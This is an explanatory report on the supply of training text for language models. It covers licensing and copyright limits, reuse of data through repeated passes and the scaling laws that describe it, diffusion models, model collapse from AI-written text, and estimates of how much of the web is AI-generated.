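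The worst outcome for developers would be a rule that they need permission to train on any copyrighted text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gives some idea of how much text they could still use. Its creators gathered 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, which they believed was the largest such collection. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as early Llama models trained with similar computation. At four bytes per token, the collection holds about 2 trillion tokens, which is enough to train a small model, but DeepSeek's largest model used 33 trillion.

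### Licences and scanned books

Some publishers block crawlers to sell access. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, began blocking all bots except those on an approved list. The list includes three OpenAI crawlers, Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. OpenAI has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with News Corp, Dow Jones's parent company.

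Deals like this add less text to the total supply than one might expect from their price, because much of it was already on the web and counted in estimates of the stock. They mainly affect who can use the text. OpenAI can keep collecting new articles from Dow Jones, while a university or start-up that respects robots.txt cannot.

Developers can get text without negotiating by buying printed books. Alsup's ruling allowed Anthropic to buy paper copies, cut off the bindings, scan the pages and destroy the originals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, but it gives developers a lawful method for acquiring books that are not online.

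Books would not relieve a shortage in the volume of text, though. Seven million books of 100,000 tokens each would provide 700 billion tokens, less than 1% of the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web. Developers want books because they are edited and sustain an argument or story over hundreds of pages, which few web pages do.

### Private text

Private platforms hold far more text than the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold about another quadrillion. They added both to a high estimate of the indexed web, also about a quadrillion, and concluded that tripling the supply would delay running out of text by a year and a half. If the indexed web instead holds 510 trillion tokens, their central estimate, the private text would increase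 the supply almost fivefold and the delay would be a little over two years.

They gave three reasons to expect less. Training on private messages would violate people's privacy and would probably bring legal challenges. Social media posts are likely to be worse training material than web pages. And competing companies control the platforms, so no developer is likely to get all the text for one training run.

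A company can still use what its own customers produce. Meta owns four of the five services that Villalobos and colleagues named as examples (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger), so the division of data among companies is less of an obstacle for it than for most developers. Companies' policies on using customer data vary. Nature reported in December 2024 that Meta trained on audio and images from its virtual-reality headsets, and that the transcription service Otter trained on its users' recordings after removing identifying details. Zoom's terms ruled out training on its customers' calls.

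### The shortage of Chinese text

The world total is also divided very unevenly between languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, cites an estimate by the internet tracker W3Techs that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English. If Chinese pages are of average length, the indexed web contains about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese text, of which perhaps 1.3 trillion would be good enough for training.

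That is a small fraction of the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's largest training run, so most of those tokens must have come from elsewhere, such as text in other languages, code or repeated passes over the same text. Chinese developers have evidently built strong models despite the shortage. They are more likely to have trouble covering some topics, since English pages may contain little about Chinese medical practice or local regulations.

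Much Chinese writing is inside apps rather than on the open web. Stan reports that WeChat, a messaging and social media service, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, do not share data with outside developers. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, in fields including manufacturing, health care and finance. Records from factories and hospitals could fill gaps that more web pages would not, but the plan will succeed only if the owners of those records contribute useful material.

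### Months or years

If demand for text doubles every year, losing half the supply means developers use up the available text only one year sooner. The table applies the same calculation to the restrictions described above.

| Share of text lost | What it represents | Date moves forward by |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Sites that refused AI crawlers, as measured by Fan and colleagues | 6 weeks |
| 33% | The highest share Longpre and colleagues found among large domains | 7 months |
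| 50% | Roughly the share from sites with restrictive terms of service | 1 year |
| 98% | Everything outside an openly licensed collection the size of the Common Pile | 5.6 years |

Crawler restrictions therefore bring forward the date when developers run out of text by months, even for a developer that obeys all of them. Only a general requirement to get permission to use text would bring it forward by years. Under such a requirement, the date would already have passed unless developers could license a large part of the web. No US court has yet imposed this requirement on developers of language models.

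## How many times can the same text be used?

A developer that cannot get more text can train on its existing text more than once, and Epoch AI's forecast assumes that developers will.

Repetition can help because each pass over a text changes the model's parameters only slightly, so a second pass can strengthen patterns the model learned only weakly the first time. But repetition can also cause overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to other text. Researchers detect overfitting by measuring the loss on text they have kept out of training. When a model overfits, that loss starts to rise even though the model keeps getting better at predicting its training text.

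### What each extra pass is worth

Until 2023, most developers of large language models trained on nearly all of their text only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much further passes over the same text improve a model. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens in total and for up to 1,500 passes.

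One set of experiments held the computation fixed and varied the amount of distinct text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. On 19 language tasks, smaller models trained on repeated text showed no significant difference from those trained on distinct text, up to about four passes.

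Muennighoff and colleagues then extended the scaling law to cover repetition. They assumed that each reading of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the effective data:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. The experiments gave R* = 15.4, so each reading is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

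Four passes include three repeats, so R is 3. The repeats add 15.4 × (1 − e^(−0.195)), or 2.7 times the distinct text, so four passes are worth 3.7 times as much text as one. For 40 passes, R is 39 and the repeats add 14.2 times the distinct text, for a total of 15.2 times. The first three repeats are therefore worth almost as much as fresh text, while the next 36 add only 11.4 times the distinct text. The total cannot exceed 16.4 times the distinct text, regardless of the number of passes.

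Getting the most out of a small dataset takes far more computation than training on it once. With 100 million distinct tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues reached the lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as in compute-optimal single-pass training. This took about 7,000 times as much computation.

They also tried adding computer code when text was scarce. Models whose training data was up to half Python code did as well on language tasks as models trained on text alone. They expected that doubling the data with code and then training on it four times would work about as well as having eight times as much distinct data. That would help a developer with little text in a particular language, but not one that already trains on all the code it can find.

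In the formula, the value of repeats can fall to zero but not below, so it cannot describe overfitting, which matters when the number of passes is large. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula, and they report that it greatly underestimates the loss of models that failed partway through training, such as those trained for 44 passes. They suspected that better training settings would prevent these failures. The figure of 15.2 for 40 passes is therefore what a developer might get if it prevented overfitting.

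### Stronger regularisation and groups of models

Kim and colleagues looked for such settings by asking how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, starting with the usual approach of making more passes over the text and adding parameters. Too much of either made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

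Kim and colleagues' first remedy was stronger regularisation, which covers methods that discourage a model from memorising. They used weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keeps reinforcing it. They found that the best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times higher than the 0.1 that developers commonly use.

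With strong weight decay, models trained on the same text kept improving as their number of parameters grew. Their loss approached an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best result without strong weight decay. The best number of passes through the text was still only 8 to 16.

The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of documents. The benefit may arise because each model learns somewhat different patterns and the average draws on all of them. The estimated limit, as both the number of models and their size increase, was 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

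The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinite computation. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, gave a gain equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. A single strongly regularised model gave a gain equivalent to having 2.09 times as much.

An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run because every model in it must process every request. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation with distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over a single model and took an eighth as much computation to run.

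They also tested their methods on mathematical text, using a model with 3 billion parameters that Meta had already trained. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained further on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Part of this apparent gain of more than 17 times in data efficiency came from updating the parameters after smaller batches of text, which was not done for the model trained on 73 billion tokens. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Repeating the text as well raised it to 35.8%, and combining eight copies raised it to 40.6%.

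When training models from scratch, Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion distinct tokens. DeepSeek's largest disclosed training run used about 20,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues predict from fitted curves that the gain will persist with more data, but the curves are fitted to four dataset sizes, and the points for the ensembles are estimates of what infinitely large groups of models would achieve.

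### Scaling laws that include overfitting

If repetition can do harm, a scaling law for limited text needs a term for that harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, propose one. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh and then adds a penalty:

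L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

The last term is the penalty, and the constant P sets its size. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token, because a large model can memorise a small dataset more easily. Among models trained for several passes, this law explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula, even after Lovelace and colleagues had refitted that formula's constant to their own runs.

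They also refitted the 2023 formula to other sets of runs. The table shows the resulting constants and the value of repetition each implies, as a multiple of the distinct text.

| Runs used for the fit | R* | Value of 4 passes | Value of 16 passes | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 experiments, original fit | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| 2023 experiments, refitted in 2026 | 23.8 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 24.8 |
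| 2026 experiments, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| 2026 experiments, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 15.0 |

In all four fits, four passes over a text are worth as much as one pass over 3.5 to 3.8 times as much distinct text. Their estimates of the maximum value of repeated passes differ by almost a factor of three, so claims about dozens of passes are much less certain than claims about a few.

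The two laws also led to opposite advice on using extra computation. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting more of it into passes than into parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants for single-pass training, which Muennighoff's team had estimated from DeepMind's data instead of its own runs. When Lovelace's team corrected this, the older law also favoured larger models.

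They then trained the model that each law predicted would be best for 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation. They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. The original Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, led to a model with 700 million parameters, trained for 10 passes, that had a perplexity of 20.4. The 2023 law's model had 950 million parameters, trained for 7 passes, and had a perplexity of 19.3. The new law's model had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for 3 passes, and had a perplexity of 17.7.

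Lovelace and colleagues also confirmed the value of strong weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. But it made models worse when they were trained on each text only once, so strong weight decay is useful only when text is scarce relative to computation.

A second 2026 law concerns the value of additional text. In the Chinchilla formula, the terms for model size and data are separate, so more text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found otherwise. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens, choosing the best number of passes and weight decay in each case. Larger models gained more from extra text. The researchers propose a law that puts both terms inside one power:

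L = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

In this form, the larger term acts as a bottleneck, so adding text does little when the model is too small, and adding parameters does little when the text is too limited. The constant r sets how abruptly one bottleneck gives way to the other. Xu and colleagues fitted the law to datasets of up to 300 million tokens, then used it to predict the losses with 400 million. Its typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula. If the pattern holds for bigger models, a shortage of distinct text will limit developers more as their models grow.

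### Repeating only the scarce text

Developers can repeat only their best or rarest sources and train on the rest once. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this approach at Apple in more than 2,000 training runs, using models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. In each run they mixed plentiful web text with a scarce source, such as German or Swahili text, mathematical web pages or scientific papers. The scarce sources ranged from 10 million to 2.5 billion tokens.

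In experiments that mixed scarce text with fresh text, models benefited from training on the scarce text 15 to 20 times. For example, one model with 539 million parameters trained on about 54 billion tokens, but only 50 million distinct tokens of German were available. It predicted German best when German made up 1.9% of its training data, which is about a billion tokens, or 20 passes over the German text. The fresh English text in the rest of the mixture acts as regularisation, so the model can train on the German more times before it overfits.

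Even in a mixture, text can be repeated only so many times before it harms the model. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Hernandez and colleagues that repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models overfit after fewer passes than small ones but still reached a lower loss.

Loosening a quality filter can work better than repeating the small amount of text that passes a strict one. When Sedova and colleagues trained on only the top 1% of web pages by quality, they had 26 million tokens, and their best loss was 2.80. Training on pages ranked between the top 1% and the top 10% lowered the loss to 2.33, because there were many more of these pages and the model repeated each one less often.

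These results help a developer that is short of high-quality text or of text on a particular subject. They help less if the developer has used up the web, because the method needs plenty of fresh text to mix with the scarce source.

### Models that learn by filling in gaps

Some researchers have proposed diffusion language models, which appear to gain more from repeated text than ordinary language models do. An ordinary model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. To train a diffusion model, the software masks a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write new text, the model starts with every position masked and fills them in over several steps.

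A diffusion model has to predict a new random set of masked tokens each time it trains on a sentence, while an ordinary model makes the same predictions on every pass. A ten-token sentence gives an ordinary model ten predictions to make, but its tokens can be masked in 1,024 ways. Having a model rephrase documents also adds variety between passes.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models and 100 diffusion models. The models had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters and were trained for up to 800 passes over 25 million to 100 million distinct tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model was trained for 50 passes and the best diffusion model for 500. When the researchers fitted the 2023 formula to the diffusion models, R* was about 500 instead of 15.

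The constant compares repeated text with fresh text for the same kind of model, so it doesn't show that diffusion models get 500 times as much out of a dataset as ordinary models do. Diffusion models learn slowly from fresh text. Earlier studies that Prabhudesai and colleagues cite found that diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much computation to match an ordinary model in single-pass training.

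A direct comparison showed a much smaller advantage for diffusion models. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model trained on 500 million distinct tokens did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion distinct tokens, a threefold gain. In their largest test, they trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters each for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on coding tests.

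Repeating a small dataset did not make up for everything it lacked. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters scored 33% on the MMLU exam after 480 passes over 1 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the same exam, and random guessing gives 25%.

Other researchers have questioned whether diffusion itself is responsible for the gain. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) describes an experiment that separated the masked input from the rest of the diffusion method. An ordinary model trained to predict the next token with some of its input tokens hidden did almost exactly as well as a full diffusion model, while an ordinary model without masking overfitted. Ni and colleagues, however, found that adding noise to an ordinary model's input helped but did not close the gap.

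Another objection, from Xu and colleagues, was that the earlier comparisons had used a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had shown to be far too low for ordinary models that repeat their text. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 257-million-parameter model and 100 million distinct tokens. With the low setting, the ordinary model had a loss of 3.88 and the diffusion model 3.60. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.42 and 3.48, respectively. The diffusion model's figure is an upper bound on its true loss, so the two are effectively tied. Tests with 140 million and 664 million parameters gave similar results.

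This is good evidence that weak regularisation explains most of the advantage seen in small experiments. It is weaker evidence about Ni and colleagues' coding test, which used 100 times as much distinct text.

Masking still appears to help somewhat. Xu and colleagues added masked passages to the training of ordinary models that already used strong weight decay, and estimated that this improved the models as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. They also report that accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would give 50%, so neither model did much better than guessing.

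### How far reuse could stretch the supply

If there are 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text, four passes over them would be worth about 370 trillion tokens by the 2023 formula. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock, so the forecast that text will run short around 2028 already includes the easiest gains from repetition.

Sixteen passes would be equivalent to about 1,060 trillion tokens, and unlimited passes to about 1,640 trillion. If demand for text doubles every year, it would reach 370 trillion tokens, the equivalent of four passes, in late 2028, 1,060 trillion in the spring of 2030 and 1,640 trillion at the start of 2031. Going beyond four passes would therefore postpone the shortage by about two years at most. With the lower constant that Lovelace and colleagues found for standard weight decay, the delay would be a little over a year.

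The additional computation is manageable at first. A repeated token takes as much computation as a fresh one, but the model learns less from it. For a model of a given size, 16 passes over the same text take about 1.5 times as much computation as getting the same result with fresh text, and 40 passes take 2.6 times as much. If developers' computation grows fourfold a year, it would increase by these factors in about four and eight months, respectively.

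The methods that Kim and colleagues tested use far more computation. Their best ensemble had five models, each with 140 times as many parameters as compute-optimal training would use for that amount of text. Each model made about 16 passes over the text. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 11,000 times the computation of one compute-optimal pass.

For 100 trillion tokens, one compute-optimal pass takes 3e27 FLOP, so the full method would take more than 3e31 FLOP. If training computation grows fourfold each year from the largest estimated run of 2025, developers would have that much in about 2033, several years after the forecast shortage. The method would help as much as having 3.75 times as much text, which would cover about two years of growth in demand. Strong weight decay on a single model would take less computation and could help sooner.

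All these experiments are much smaller than leading developers' training runs. The largest model in the 2023 study had 8.7 billion parameters. Ni and colleagues' longest runs processed 1.5 trillion tokens, but only 10 billion were distinct. DeepSeek's largest disclosed run used 33 trillion tokens.

Muennighoff and colleagues describe one larger precedent, Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters. Its developers made 4.25 passes over their data, and the model improved throughout. Repetition therefore helped, but the developers did not measure how much it helped relative to fresh text, because they did not compare Galactica with a model trained on a single pass of fresh text.

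Lovelace and colleagues caution that they cannot confirm that their law holds at the scale of leading models. In a rough calculation for a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion distinct tokens, whether four passes over the data are better than one depends on which constants are used in the simplest version of the law. With the constants from their own runs at standard weight decay, the three extra passes lower the data term by 0.0023 but add a penalty of 0.0035, which makes the model slightly worse. With the constants they fitted to the 2023 experiments, the extra passes lower the data term by 0.0086 and add a penalty of only 0.0004, which makes the model better.

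Both sets of constants come from datasets hundreds or thousands of times smaller than 100 trillion tokens, so neither answer is reliable. Epoch AI's allowance for repeated passes depends on the same kind of extrapolation.

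## Does training on AI-written text make models worse?

A developer that has repeated its text as often as is useful might next train on text written by models. It may also do so unintentionally, because web crawlers now collect AI-written pages too. Either could lead to model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety over generations of models. Researchers largely agree that collapse happens when AI-written text replaces human text, but they disagree about what happens when developers mix the two.

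### Collapse in the simplest model

Even a model as simple as a normal distribution, or bell curve, can collapse. It has only two parameters, the mean and the variance, which measures how widely values spread around the mean. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of n people, fits a normal distribution to them, and draws n new heights from the fitted curve. The researcher then throws the old heights away and fits a new curve to the new ones. Each round is one generation.

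The maximum-likelihood estimate is the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance of the heights from the sample's own mean. Because that mean is closer to the sampled heights than the true mean is, the estimate tends to be slightly low. If the true variance is V, the sample mean varies around the true mean with a variance of V/n, and the expected estimate is V − V/n, or V × (1 − 1/n). The next generation starts from this smaller figure, so the expected variance after g generations is:

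V × (1 − 1/n)^g

With 100 heights per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation, leaving about 37% after 100 generations. A few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull this average up. In a typical run, only about 13% remains. The centre of the curve also wanders, typically ending up about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from where it began.

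Rare values disappear first. In the original distribution, about one height in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If 37% of the variance remains and the mean has not moved, only about one in 1.4 million is that far from it. Heights more than one original standard deviation from the mean are still about a third as common as before.

Correcting the variance estimate for bias does not prevent collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero when each generation uses unbiased estimates and a fixed sample size. The estimate is right on average, but each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and losses outweigh gains of the same percentage. For example, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the starting value.

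Words and facts can disappear in a similar way. If a phrase appears in a share q of all documents, the chance that a sample of M documents misses it is (1 − q)^M. With 100 documents, the chance of vanishing in a single generation is about one in 38,000 for a phrase with a 10% share, 37% for one with a 1% share, and 90% for one with a 0.1% share. A model that only counts phrases gives a missing one a probability of zero, so no later generation can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues show that this process eventually leaves only one possibility, and that each possibility's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

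A larger dataset protects common material from being lost, but not the rarest material. Something expected to appear only once has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all, however large the dataset is.

Sampling is the main source of error in this theory, but real models have two more. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also fail to find the best parameters. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

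### The 2024 experiment with language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model that Meta had already trained. They trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on the resulting dataset, which was the same size as the original, and repeated the procedure for several generations.

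The published samples show how the text deteriorated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model produced muddled sentences about church architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced some strange text that the first model would almost never have generated.

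The damage depended on whether any human text remained in the training data. With none, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean either that the scores ranged from 20 to 28 or that they rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly. Repetitive output was not the cause, because penalizing repeated phrases made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

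This was a harsh test because the researchers dropped nearly all the human text after the first generation and produced the new text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Beam search favours common wording, so it removes some rare material before the next model begins training. Yarin Gal, one of the researchers, later argued that collapse was important to consider but not the imminent disaster some news coverage had described, according to Communications of the ACM (2025).

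### Replacing human text or adding to it

Web archives keep old pages when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared replacing the previous dataset with each model generation's output to adding that output to all the data collected so far (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024).

Researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. The loss on held-out stories rose with each generation of models when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed the same or fell when synthetic stories were added to it. Under replacement, the models deteriorated faster when sampling favoured probable words more strongly. This suggests that beam search, which also favours probable text, contributed to the damage in the *Nature* experiment.

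To explain the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model trains on one batch of real data. Each later model receives another batch of the same size, with answers generated by the previous model plus random noise.

Under replacement, each fit equals the previous fit plus the effect of the newest noise. These effects are independent, so their expected squares add, and the error after n generations is n times the first model's.

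Under accumulation, the model at generation n trains on n equal batches, and the newest batch has a weight of only 1/n. The older batches keep the fit where it was, apart from that small pull:

new fit = previous fit + (effect of new noise)/n

Squaring the error turns 1/n into 1/n², so the total error, relative to the first model's, is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

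Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a procedure where the dataset grows as fast as under accumulation but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The error is then proportional to the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows slowly but has no upper limit. The table gives the error under each procedure as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Generation | Replace, fixed size | Replace, growing dataset | Accumulate |
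|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

By the hundredth generation, real data makes up only 1% of the accumulated dataset, but it still limits the error, partly because the early synthetic batches came from models that had drifted very little.

Adding more synthetic text alone is a weaker protection. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, use a different statistical setting and treat repeated training as a random walk in which larger samples produce smaller steps. They show that when the estimates are unbiased, the sample must grow faster than linearly to prevent collapse. The middle column of the table shows why linear growth is not enough.

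Results were less consistent outside language. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation kept the loss roughly steady for a model that generates molecular shapes. For a model trained on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the deterioration but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The language test was also limited because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the "human" data was already synthetic and much less varied than the web.

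Later work supports the main distinction. *Collapse or Thrive* reports further tests on two statistical models and on language models given additional training. It also concludes that collapse can be contained. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents a proof that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data completely replaces real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

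*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds a condition for systems that first select variables and then fit a model to them. Accumulation helps these systems only if the first step keeps the variables that matter, because fitting cannot restore any that were dropped.

Developers who deliberately generate training text also keep human text in the mixture. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) explains that the makers of FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token dataset of rephrased web pages, combine it with original pages partly to avoid collapse.

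### Why researchers disagree about small amounts

Some researchers are much more pessimistic about mixing. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved in *Strong Model Collapse* that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise warns that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then almost impossible.

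A simple average shows how so little data could have this effect. Suppose 0.1% of a dataset comes from a source whose values are too high by b, and this share stays the same as the dataset grows. More data reduces the random error, but the average still settles 0.001 × b above the true value. In the scaling law, such a bias would act as an extra constant, so the loss would level off above E however many tokens the developer added.

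In this example, the squared error levels off at a millionth of b², which a developer would notice only once nearly every other source of error was even smaller. A 10% share with the same bias would produce a squared error 10,000 times as large. A proof that improvement stops therefore doesn't establish that the model becomes useless, or how much performance a developer would lose in practice.

The two theories are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that error need not grow forever, while Dohmatob and colleagues proved that it may stop falling. Whether either result counts as model collapse depends on how the term is defined. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers have used it for several distinct failures, as *Context Collapse* reports.

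Gerstgrasser and colleagues treat collapse as error that keeps growing from one generation to the next, which accumulation prevents. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead defines collapse as error significantly higher than a model would have after training on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, accumulation doesn't prevent collapse even in the linear model. After 100 generations, its error is 1.63 times that of the first model. With 100 large batches of real data, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of the first model's, so accumulation leaves it about 160 times as high.

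This comparison matters more for a data shortage than whether error stays bounded. The linear model did not improve when trained on 99 additional batches of its predecessors' output. The analysis shows that a developer can add synthetic text without error growing indefinitely, but not that synthetic text can replace new human writing. It assumes that nobody checks or selects the models' output, so a developer who filters out mistakes may do better.

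Average error can also hide early collapse, so researchers would need separate tests of rare facts and unusual styles to detect it.

### How much of the web AI has written

The risk for developers who collect web pages depends on how much AI-written text those pages contain. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey, covers 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

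| Pages in the August 2026 snapshot | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |

The last two rows rank sites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how well linked those sites are. The most central group includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union, and the least central includes small businesses and personal sites. The two least central groups accounted for almost four-fifths of the increase since late 2021. A developer who favours well-linked or institutional sites would therefore collect less AI-written text than one who samples pages at random.

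These figures depend on software detectors, which sometimes flag human writing as AI-written and sometimes miss AI-written text. Visokay and colleagues measured the first kind of error by running their detectors on web snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI-written text. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. They measured the second kind on text of known origin, where Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text but only 36% of AI-generated text in other languages. They then used these rates in a statistical model to correct the raw counts.

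The correction is imperfect, because the estimates for 2019 range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how central the sites were, although the true share must have been close to zero. A second detector performed little better than chance on web pages, so the results depend mainly on Open Pangram. The study also had no labelled sample of recent web pages for checking how often Open Pangram misses AI text on them. On the other hand, the detectors tend to miss the same texts, which would make the estimate too low.

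*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey that used the same main detector, found significant signs of AI authorship in only 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. The survey did not correct for detector errors. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human pages and caught 72% of AI pages, the corrected share would be about 13%, still far below 32.8%.

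Differences in method may explain part of the remaining gap. Pew Research Center, which published the smaller survey, set the threshold to match a commercial detector. At that setting, Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. A stricter threshold would also miss more AI text. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while the Pew researchers analysed the full body text of each page. The true share for English pages is therefore uncertain by up to a factor of three, although both surveys show a rapid rise.

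The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of the July 2026 pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages state a publication date, so this group may not represent all new writing. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the firm Graphite in which the AI-written share of new English-language articles stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The overall share can keep rising even while the share among new articles is stable, because new pages add to or replace older ones.

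A page that counts as AI-edited may still contain information that only a person could have supplied. For example, a restaurant owner who has a chatbot polish a menu description adds new facts to the web that a model can learn. The surveys therefore measure how often AI has shaped a page's wording, rather than the share of pages that only repeat what models already knew.

### Are models trained on newer crawls worse?

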